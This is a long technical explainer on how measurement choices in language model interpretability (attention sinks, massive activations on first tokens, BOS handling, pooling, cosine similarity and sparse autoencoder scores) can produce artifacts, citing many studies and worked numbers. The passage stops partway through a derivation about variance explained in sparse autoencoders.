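# Separating Measurement Artifacts from Real Structure in Language Model Interpretability

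## What counts as a measurement artifact in an interpretability result?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. A language model learns from text rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so its developers can read every parameter and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that aims to reverse engineer networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Its two basic objects are features and circuits. A feature is an interpretable property that the network encodes, usually as a direction in the space of its internal values, and a circuit is the smallest part of the network that carries out a given task.

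Researchers also offer findings of this kind as evidence about safety, for example as evidence that a model does or does not represent deception while it answers. These findings come from a long procedure, which may itself produce some of the structure in a result. An artifact is anything in a result that comes from the measurement or analysis procedure rather than from the system under study. Nuisance structure, by contrast, exists in the model but is irrelevant to the question, and an analyst can mistake it for the answer.

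### The model and the methods

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary also includes special tokens that mark structure, such as the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that many models place before every input. The model keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head assigns weights that sum to one to the current token and every earlier one, then outputs the weighted average of value vectors computed from those tokens. A normalization step rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each layer uses it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each vocabulary entry, and a higher score means a more probable next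 token. The intermediate values in this computation are called activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts labels from a model's activations. A researcher supplies the labels, such as "true" and "false" for a set of statements. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the labels, but the model may not use that information.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no labels. In the notation of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the SAE takes an activation vector x, computes a usually much longer vector z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc) in which most entries are zero, and reconstructs x as W_dec·z + b_dec. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and too many active entries. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. The result is a list of unnamed features active on each token. A person,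 or more often another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and describes it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats such features as candidates until an intervention shows that they affect behaviour.

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, removes or replaces part of a model's activity to see what changes. Neel Nanda demonstrates it in *Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library that records and edits activations. He uses GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that remains a standard test subject. When he sets the value vectors of one attention head in the first layer to zero, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rises from 3.999 to 5.453 on the test sentence.

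Activation patching needs two prompts. In Nanda's example John and Mary go to a store, Mary gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model should name John as the recipient; in the corrupted version John is the giver. The logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary" is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. The experimenter copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and reports

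(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

so that 0 means no recovery of the right answer and 1 means full recovery. Repeating this at every layer and position gives a map. In GPT-2 small the decisive information stays on the second mention of the giver's name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the final token.

Steering adds or removes a direction in the activations while the model writes, and researchers observe the effect as a change in the text. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) discusses steering alongside newer methods in which an auxiliary model turns activations directly into sentences.

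### Where distortion enters

All of these methods are part of a measurement pipeline that turns prompts into a score, a map or a description, and each stage can introduce artifacts into the result.

The choice of prompts can produce an artifact. GPT-2 small tends to give common tokens higher logits whatever the context, and Nanda finds that it favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1.2 logits, roughly a third of the effect of the circuit that picks out the right name. If John were the right answer in every prompt, a researcher would credit the circuit with a difference that comes from word frequency. Adding a BOS token can also change the measurement, and on a similar sentence about Claire and Mary it raises the logit difference from 2.782 to 6.754. The size of that jump may be peculiar to the sentence, because "Claire" splits into two tokens when it opens the text, and the split probably also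 disturbs the circuit. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results depend on the pair of prompts, how the experimenter corrupts one of them, the size of the patched piece and the metric.

Then the analyst decides which token positions to record. If researchers train an SAE on text that starts with a BOS token and later apply it to text without one, the SAE processes the first real word as though it were the extreme activation found at that position in training. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes this mismatch. In that set-up, a study of how the model represents opening words would measure the effect of position instead.

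Pooling can make the problem worse. Many analyses average the activations over a passage into a single vector. If a passage has 20 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, the other 19 together contribute less than a fifth as much to the average as the first does, even if they all point the same way.

A summary statistic may measure something close to, but different from, the property of interest. To check whether an SAE has recovered a known direction, researchers commonly take the cosine similarity between that direction and the closest column of W_dec. But the encoder determines whether a feature activates on a given input, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out, so a feature can match the direction almost perfectly and still not activate on the inputs that matter. Fitting an SAE also introduces arbitrary variation, because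 SAEs learn different features from identical data when only the random starting point changes. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues cite this finding in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) as one reason for testing how stable SAE scores are.

The last stage is often an automated judge, a language model that grades the descriptions of features. In one common test, the judge is given a description and a text window with some tokens marked, and answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen examined stored runs of this test for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 small features. The pipeline had cut each positive example as a 17-token window around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak nearly always fell on the ninth token. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, ignoring the description, reached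 a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on positive and on negative examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. In the few items where this rule gave the wrong answer, the judges rarely followed it, so they were probably using the descriptions. Their scores on this test cannot establish that, however, because a rule that ignores the descriptions scores higher.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much such grades vary. For one metric on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance in grades, while the design of the SAE, which the grades are meant to compare, accounted for less than 7%.

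### One attention map, three readings

An attention map is a grid with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token that receives attention. In many maps the first column is bright and nearly everything else is dark. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Whether the bright column is an artifact, a nuisance or a discovery depends on how the analyst made the map and what they want to know.

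Take an analyst who adds up each column to score how much attention each token receives overall. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first column has an entry in every row and the last column has one entry. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, prove that this alone makes the expected totals fall from left to right, under the assumption that the vectors behind the attention weights are random. The size of the effect follows easily. Row i spreads a total weight of one over i tokens, which gives each 1/i on average, and the expected total for column j is therefore

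1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n.

In a text of 100 tokens, the attention total is about 5.19 for the first token, 0.71 for the fiftieth and 0.01 for the last, although by construction no token matters more than any other. This tilt toward early tokens is an artifact. Gu and colleagues found it in software that saves memory by discarding tokens with low totals. When LLaMA 2 processed a 3,600-token text, the software discarded a disproportionate share of the tokens after position 1,500. They correct for this by summing only the most recent rows, so that the total for every token before those rows has the same number of terms.

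Summing exaggerates a sink, but it cannot create one as large as those in real models. The average column total is always exactly one, and Su and colleagues cite a criterion that counts a token as a sink only when its total is more than a thousand times that average. Position also has a real effect that correcting the column totals does not remove. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), restricting attention to earlier tokens means that later tokens draw on vectors that already contain the earlier ones, and that the first token's influence grows with each layer regardless of the text's meaning.

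Now suppose that the analyst has dropped the totals, looks at single rows, and still finds most of the weight on the first token. The model really does allocate its attention this way. If the question is which words matter, however, the weight is a nuisance. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found across several models that the first token's value vector is close to zero, and that setting it to exactly zero costs almost no performance. A weight multiplied by nearly nothing adds nearly nothing, so the output of the head reduces to

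(1 − sink weight) × (weighted average over the other tokens).

At the last word of "The film was not good", an attention head might put 80% of its attention on "The", 15% on "not" and 5% on the rest. Here "The" is an attention sink whose weight doesn't reach the output, and "not" has three quarters of the weight that does. Someone who took the attention map at face value would wrongly conclude that "The" was the decisive word.

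This treatment is safe only when the first token is empty. Su and colleagues define a sink by the mismatch between the attention a token receives and the little it contributes, not by high attention alone. That mismatch may not hold in models that process images as well as text, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. An analyst should therefore inspect or ablate the value vector before discarding the column.

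If the question is instead how attention heads switch themselves off, the same 80% is the thing to study. The factor (1 − sink weight) is a gate, which here lets through a fifth of what the head would otherwise write. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two cases from earlier work. One head in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the BOS token. A head in Llama 2-7B shows varied attention patterns on computer code but concentrates on the first position on Wikipedia text. Because attention weights must sum to one, both heads do nothing by placing their weight on the sink.

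Deleting the first column and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one helped with the first question, but it would ruin the second by erasing the record of the switch. The rescaling would also create a new artifact. In a dormant head with 99.9% of its weight on the sink, it would magnify the remaining 0.1% into what looks like a confident pattern over the words.

An analyst can often tell an artifact from nuisance structure by checking what changes it. The left-to-right tilt disappears when the analyst changes the sum and leaves the model alone, whereas a real sink changes only when the model does. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports one such change to the model, a version trained with a separate, learnable place for surplus attention. The added place absorbed much of the weight in some heads, but the first token remained the sink in others.

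### How far the laboratory comparison goes

Experimental scientists are familiar with results that come from the apparatus or the analysis rather than from the thing being studied. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analyzed the data with a method then in common use. They found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because the analysis tested many small volumes without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness, and reports plausible explanations from networks with random weights. In both fields, a conventional analysis can produce a presentable finding where there is nothing to find, and the error can't be detected from the finding alone.

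A brain scanner records a noisy and indirect trace of neural activity, but a researcher with access to a language model can directly read out every activation as the computer calculated it. Nanda's notebook runs GPT-2 small twice on one sentence, stops the second run after the first layer, and confirms that the attention weights are identical. Numerical precision can still cause small discrepancies, and conventions can differ. By default, the older interface of the TransformerLens library subtracts the mean from whatever a layer writes to the residual stream, which changes the recorded vectors but not the model's predictions. The newer interface keeps the original weights and returns matching activations, according to TransformerLens. Two researchers could therefore record different vectors from the same model without either making a mistake. Unlike the random noise that a physicist has to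 estimate, these differences are known and fixed, and researchers could identify them from a log of the settings.

Running a language model again on the same prompt returns the same numbers, including any mistakes, so repetition doesn't show how much a measurement varies, as it would in a laboratory. The informative variation has to come from other prompts, other random seeds, other ways of summarising, or a different model.

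*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the failures of interpretability methods into four kinds, none of which is sensor noise. First, an estimate may depend on the sample of prompts or the random seed. Second, even the best explanation of the permitted type may fit the model poorly. Third, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, and more precise recording would not resolve this. Fourth, a researcher may measure one thing and claim another, for example by showing that a probe can decode a concept and reporting that the model uses it.

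Interpretability researchers can check for these artifacts in ways that neuroscientists cannot. The same paper notes that the system is fully accessible, that any intervention is possible, and that a researcher can build a comparison network in which the supposed mechanism cannot exist. With a few lines of code, a researcher can scramble a language model's connections, run the identical experiment and then restore the original, which nobody can do with a living brain.

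## Why do first tokens and special tokens carry such large signals?

Researchers observed attention sinks before today's large models existed. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues recount in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov described "null attention" in 2019, and that two groups studying BERT, a Google model that reads a whole text at once, reported heads that performed a "no-op". According to Su and colleagues, early heads in BERT attend to the special token that opens the input, middle heads to the separator token that marks where a sentence ends, and deep heads to full stops. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues (2024) coined the term "attention sink" and found that models that attend only to a window of recent tokens need the sink tokens to stay available to keep their performance.

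Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) then showed that the same tokens also carry a few enormous values, which they called massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses their criterion, which requires the largest value in a layer's activations to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. These values appear in a few fixed dimensions, mostly on first tokens, punctuation and words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". They hardly depend on the text, so they behave like constants.

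### How the signal forms

Softmax, the function that turns match scores into attention weights, makes a sink useful. A head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a query vector from the attending token with a key vector from the other one. Token j then receives the weight

e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)),

where s_j is its score. Since the weights must sum to one, low scores everywhere do not silence the head. If 100 tokens all match equally badly, each gets 1%, and the head writes an average of 100 irrelevant value vectors into the residual stream. If one token scores 6 higher than the rest, it takes about 80% of the weight, as "The" did in the example of "The film was not good". Besides a nearly empty value vector, a good sink therefore needs a key that matches almost any query.

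*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that named massive activations) traces how the first position in Llama and Qwen models acquires such a key. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so every head puts all its weight on that token, and the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Every later token receives a blend of information from itself and earlier tokens.

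Blending shortens vectors, because their differences partly cancel. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, work this out for value vectors of length one that all have cosine similarity α with a common axis. The expected squared length of a head's output is

α² + (1 − α²) · Σ p_i²,

where the p_i are the attention weights. At the first position the sum is 1, and so is the result. With ten equal weights the sum is 0.1, and for α = 0.5 the squared length drops to 0.325. In Llama-3.1-8B the measured length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. The gap is modest, but it marks the first position reliably.

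A feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, then magnifies this mark. In these models the block multiplies two linear readings of its input. Sun and colleagues found that in one early block of Llama 2 7B the two readings nearly coincide for a few output dimensions, which gives

output ≈ λ (s · h)²,

where h is the normalized input, s a fixed direction and λ a very large constant. Because of the square, a token with a tenth of the alignment produces a hundredth of the output. The affected dimensions share almost the same s, so they all spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second of 32 layers. The residual stream carries the spike upward until the next-to-last layer writes roughly the opposite values and cancels it.

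Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first in a text. When Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary item in that position, between 98.4% and 99.9% did so, depending on the model. Most exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text. Full stops and newlines can also develop massive activations later in a text, because several early heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself, much as the first token can attend only to itself.

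The spike affects attention through the normalization step before each block. RMSNorm, the form that Llama uses, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of dimensions. If a vector has 4,096 dimensions, with two entries at 1,000 and the rest around 1, normalization reduces the two large entries to about 45 and the others to about 0.045. In an ordinary token, the same small entries would have stayed near 1. Because normalization almost erases the word's own content, any two tokens with massive activations enter the next attention block as nearly the same vector, and their keys are nearly the same in every prompt. In sink heads, ordinary queries lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other words.

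The last part of the mechanism is the value vector. In the Gemma 7B head that responds to apostrophes, Barbero and colleagues found that BOS has the shortest value vector in the sentence and the apostrophe has the longest.

It is less clear how abruptly the spike appears. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to one layer in each model examined. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the normalization before the feed-forward block already enlarges the first token more than the others. Sun and colleagues, however, list two such blocks for Qwen2.5 7B. Feed-forward blocks amplify the spike efficiently, but they are not necessary for it. When Sun and colleagues trained a model without any, massive activations still built up over many layers, peaking at 637 compared with 3,818 in their standard model.

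### What the sink does for the model

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends the tokens' vectors, and enough blending would make them all alike. They derive an upper bound on how much one token's input can influence another token's final vector. The bound sums over every path between the two tokens through the layers, and each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. Attention to the sink leaves less weight for other tokens, which makes these products smaller.

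To test this, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and ran Gemma 7B with and without BOS. Without it, the change spread much further into the other tokens' vectors. But Gemma 7B barely functions without BOS, so the wider spread might have another cause. Their evidence from model size avoids this problem. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a very strong sink (an average weight above 0.8 on BOS) rises from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. They also trained 120-million-parameter models on texts of different lengths. Models trained on longer texts developed more sinks, and those trained on 128-token texts developed almost none.

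A result from Sun and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They trained models of 7 billion parameters and measured the sink rate, the share of heads whose average weight on the first token passes a threshold (usually 0.3). The rate was 42.1% with a maximum length of 256 tokens and 46.0% with 4,096. They then kept the long texts but left the early positions out of the training loss, so the model was trained only on predictions with a long context before them. Leaving out the first 1,024 positions cut the sink rate to 13.0%, and leaving out 2,048 cut it to 1.2%. If sinks existed to protect long contexts, this training should have strengthened them. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks let a head ignore distant words when nearby ones are enough.

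The experiments vary slightly different things. Barbero and colleagues changed the longest context, while Sun and colleagues changed the shortest and used models nearly 60 times larger. Over-mixing may well explain why bigger models have stronger sinks, but it does not predict the collapse under long-context training.

Massive activations also make the middle-layer activations for a whole prompt appear to collapse onto very few directions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that one long vector is enough to cause this. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The leading direction accounts for at least M / (M + R) of the total squared length. In a prompt of 100 tokens whose first vector is 100 times as long as each of the rest, its share is at least 10,000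 / 10,099, or 99%, however varied the other 99 vectors are. Much of the apparent compression is therefore a property of one token, and it can affect any similarity measure or SAE score that includes that token.

In six models, the first token's long vector, the compression and the sinks appeared at the same depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret this as three stages, in which the model mixes tokens broadly in roughly the first fifth of its layers, nearly stops mixing until about 85% of the way up, and then refines its prediction. Simple classifiers do best on activations from the middle stage, between 25% and 75% of depth. Probing studies that pick the best layer will therefore often pick one where the first token is most dominant.

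### Softmax, collapse or architecture?

Researchers disagree about what causes sinks. The most widely discussed explanation is the sum-to-one rule, and the best evidence for it comes from models that have another way to turn off a head's output. Sun and colleagues gave each head a learned gate that scales its output based on the current input. The sink rate fell from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, stayed at 10.1. A gate with the same setting for every input left the sink rate at 41.3%, so sinks apparently act as an input-dependent switch. But the gated models still used softmax, so the sum-to-one rule makes sinks useful but not inevitable. The rule also does not explain why the sink is usually the first token.

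The collapse of the first token's representation into a fixed direction does explain that. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Siquan Li and colleagues (2026), who turned a token in the middle of a text into a sink by stopping it from attending to anything before it. Making a token's vector longer did not have this effect on its own. Isolation therefore seems to be what makes a token a sink, and only the first token is always isolated.

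Two experiments seem to conflict on whether a sink also needs a massive activation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B adds to BOS, and the sink rate dropped from between 0.85 and 1 to zero. This shows that the sink in one trained model depends on its massive activation, but training runs by Sun and colleagues indicate that not every model needs one to form a sink.

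Those runs changed where normalization is applied. In the usual design, called pre-norm, each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream but adds its raw output back, so nothing limits how large the stream can grow. When Sun and colleagues also normalized each block's output, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the sink rate only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. Another variant lowered the largest activation to 92 with a sink rate of 42.0%, and sinks also form in models that have no such normalization. Conversely, in the run that left the first 1,024 positions out of the loss, massive activations reached 38,470 although few heads had sinks. Pre-norm makes massive activations and sinks coincide because it lets a spike accumulate and then turns it into a constant key that is convenient for forming a sink.

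GPT-2 forms attention sinks through a different circuit. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the word itself. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, edited these parts one at a time on 300 short texts of prose, mathematics and code. Without edits, tokens in the second half of a text gave 56.3% of their attention to the first position. Setting the first token's embedding to zero left 99.7% of that attention in place. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's left only 3.0%, and removing a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query left 44.7%. Many newer models have neither this constant nor learned position vectors but still form sinks. A correction that edits one of these parts in GPT-2 may therefore have nothing to edit in Llama.

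These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Softmax makes it useful for a model to have somewhere to put surplus attention. The first token is the easiest place for the model to learn to use because it cannot attend to any other token. The architecture determines how the model implements this and how large the signals become.

### What happens when BOS is missing

An analyst has to decide whether to put BOS in front of a text, and the effect of that choice varies widely between model families. The sink rates below come from Peng and colleagues, and the perplexities, measured on Wikipedia articles, come from Owen and colleagues.

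| Model | Sink rate with BOS (%) | Sink rate without BOS (%) | Perplexity with BOS | Perplexity without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69 | 89.40 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.32 | 79.49 | 9.07 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.14 | 89.78 | 7.26 | 7.28 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45 | 1.87 | 4.99 | 5.00 |
| Gemma-7B | – | – | 6.40 | 311,000,000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | – | 5.49 | 14.35 |

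In Llama models, a token becomes the attention sink because of its position. Without BOS, the first ordinary word becomes the sink within two layers, and from the third layer of Llama-3.1-8B onward, the sink rates with and without BOS are almost identical (95.39% and 95.35%).

Mistral's sink at the first position depends almost entirely on BOS, yet the model predicts text just as well without BOS. Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral trained with a sliding attention window, so the first token kept falling outside the window and the model never learned to use position. They did not test this on models that differ only in the window. Their measure also counts only attention to the first position. Owen and colleagues still found massive activations in Mistral after removing BOS, so the sink may have moved to another token, such as a full stop, instead of disappearing.

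Gemma models need the BOS token. Without it, perplexity can reach 311 million, far worse than a blind guess over the whole vocabulary would give. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B when BOS was missing, and much smaller ones in the Gemma 3 models. An interpretability study that omitted the token would describe a model in a state its users never encounter.

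Training practice probably accounts for much of this variety. Barbero and colleagues trained small models that differed in their use of BOS. When BOS always came first during training, deleting it later cut the sink rate from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In models trained without BOS, the first word served as the sink, with a sink rate of about 65%, and adding BOS made no difference. When BOS began each document but did not always come first in the training text, deleting it lowered the sink rate from 83.33% to 50.24% and left the loss almost unchanged. Gemma behaves like the models trained with BOS always first, and Llama more like those trained with BOS only at the start of documents. Mistral fits neither pattern, because it loses the sink but keeps its performance when BOS is deleted.

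Excluding special tokens from an analysis does not always remove the large signals. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, Owen and colleagues found massive activations on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". OLMo-2 7B had none by their criterion, with or without BOS. The amount of training also matters. Peng and colleagues trained a model of about a billion parameters without BOS, and its sink rate rose from 10% after 20 billion tokens to 80% after 100 billion. A small research model may therefore lack a structure that dominates the larger model it stands in for.

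### Artifacts or working parts?

Sun and colleagues call the overlap of attention sinks and massive activations an "architectural artifact", meaning a by-product of design choices. Both phenomena are part of how the model works, not measurement artifacts, since disabling them in a trained model can ruin its predictions. Sinks let an attention head contribute nothing to the output.

Another component can do the attention sink's job. Peng and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters in several designs and averaged their scores on six benchmarks. The standard model scored 52.26 with a sink rate of 54%. A design that reserves certain dimensions for the first token, which strengthens the sink, scored 54.60 with a rate of 71%. A design with gated attention scored 54.55 with a rate of 0.5%. Strengthening the sink and nearly eliminating it helped about equally, which makes sense if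 the benefit comes from a reliable way to switch heads off rather than from the sink itself. Shi and colleagues found that slightly weakening sinks in already trained models also brought small gains.

The size of a massive activation is a poor guide to its effect on the model. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the sink rate fell to 33.8% and the model predicted text slightly worse. Once a spike is large enough to dominate its vector, normalization removes any further growth before an attention head can use it, but the full value still appears in the raw residual stream.

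## Which interpretability results do these large signals distort?

Most measures sum over tokens and dimensions, so a massive activation can distort them even though it occurs in only a few dimensions at a few token positions. When a few terms in a sum are hundreds of times larger than the rest, they largely determine the total, whatever the researcher set out to study. Massive activations would do little harm if researchers examined tokens and dimensions one at a time.

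### Attention maps

Translation models also use cross-attention, in which the part that writes the translation attends to the tokens of the source sentence. Researchers often treat it as a record of which source word each translated word came from. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) measured cross-attention in NLLB-200, a Meta model that covers 200 languages, using 1,000 English sentences translated into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo. Special tokens, chiefly the one that marks the end of the sentence, received 78% to 87% of the attention, while the words of the source sentence received only 9% to 17%.

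Their correction, content-only filtering, sets the weights of special tokens, language tags and punctuation to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. They measure how evenly attention falls on the source sentence as the cosine similarity between the average attention vector and a vector of equal weights. A sink lowers this score regardless of how the model spreads its attention across the words. If one of 22 tokens receives 83% of the attention and the other 21 share the rest equally, the score is 0.26, and removing that token raises it to 1. On the real data, filtering raised the score from 36.7% to 70.7%.

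Some conclusions drawn from the filtered maps are weaker. In the runs scored above, the model is given the correct translation up to the current word. When it has to continue its own translation, the score is 28.7% before filtering and 53.8% after, so the gap between the two modes grows from 8.0 to 16.9 points. Mutisya and Mugane say the sink had masked this larger gap, but as a share of the first mode's score the gap hardly changes, from 22% to 24%. They also describe attention in the second mode as more diffuse, although a lower score on their measure means more concentrated attention. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the language tags (about 2% of attention in one place, 40% to 45% in another), so the direction of the correction is clearer than its size.

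Filtering also treats the sink as if it added nothing to the output. Fu and colleagues found that erasing the first token's value vector barely reduces performance, but *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports worse performance in Llama-8B. There the sink's value vector points away from those of ordinary words, and gradually shrinking it to zero in layers 2 to 30 steadily raised perplexity. A short vector pointing the opposite way can cancel some of the noise from weakly attended words. A filtered map therefore shows how a head divides its attention among words, but it may omit part of the head's output.

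Deleting the first column may not remove every sink either. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that form at other tokens. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, these tokens included "1", "2" and commas.

### Cosine similarity and averages

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by both vectors' lengths. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split that sum into the contribution of each dimension and averaged each contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of the language model XLNet, one dimension out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. They called such dimensions rogue dimensions. The largest one in XLNet's final layer had a mean of 180, while the other dimensions had a mean near zero and a standard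 deviation of 0.77. If two vectors share an entry of 180 and all their other entries have a size of 0.77, their cosine similarity is at least 0.97, even if those other entries all have opposite signs in the two vectors.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether such a constant offset leaves the order of the pairs intact. They removed the dimension that contributed most to the similarities and recomputed them. In BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so a single dimension had largely determined which tokens looked alike. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the models' predictions to the same degree. Standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, brought the similarities closer to human judgments of word meaning.

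Newer work shows when such a correction helps. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders, which are models that turn a sentence into one vector. In nine of the encoders, a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance. On these nine, the best alternative beat cosine similarity by 0.055 in rank correlation with the correct answers, compared with 0.001 on the other ten. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one dimension and an average similarity of 0.996 between random sentences.

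Parupudi then removed the ten directions of greatest variance from each encoder. On the crowded encoders, this raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage over cosine, whereas removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. On the other encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014 because those directions held useful information. Removing top directions by default would therefore damage the representations of encoders that aren't crowded.

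Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, encountered the first token's effect on pooled averages while testing whether activations from one model could be transferred to another. An early version of the pipeline averaged the activations of all the tokens in a prompt. In the models whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, nearly every pair of words, including random pairs, had a similarity of about 1.000.

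For example, suppose the first token contributes the same vector of length 100 to every prompt, and each word adds three ordinary tokens of length 1. The three tokens can turn the sum by at most 1.7 degrees, so two pooled vectors are never more than 3.5 degrees apart and their cosine similarity cannot fall below 0.998. Once Cárdenas Piepereit excluded the first position, related words in Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B were significantly more similar than chance at every layer tested.

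Excluding that position did not fix every measure. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models by measuring whether the same items are similar in both. For the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and Google's FLAN-T5, it gave about 0.01 with trained weights and 0.8 with random weights, which would suggest that training destroyed the resemblance. A measure based only on whether items have the same nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with 0.18 to 0.30 for trained models and about 0.05 for random ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to a few oversized dimensions. That is plausible, given how CKA weights large values, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

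### What "99.96% of variance explained" leaves out

The fullest study of these distortions concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. They trained each SAE on five million tokens of Wikipedia text and gave it four times as many features as the model has dimensions (3,072 for GPT-2). Most were TopK SAEs, which keep the 64 most active features on each token and set the rest to zero. For most models, they trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed.

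Researchers commonly evaluate an SAE by its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which the activations vary most. Because of massive activations, PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

To see what this does to the score, split each error into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. Let V₁ be the variance along PC1, V₂ the variance in all other directions, and E₁ and E₂ the squared errors in each. Then

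FVU_total = (E₁ + E₂) / (V₁ + V₂) = [V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)] · (E₁ / V₁) + [V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)] · (E₂ / V₂).

If w₁ stands for PC1's share of the variance, V₁ / (V₁ + V₂), this becomes

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content,

where FVU_content is the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1. The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁).

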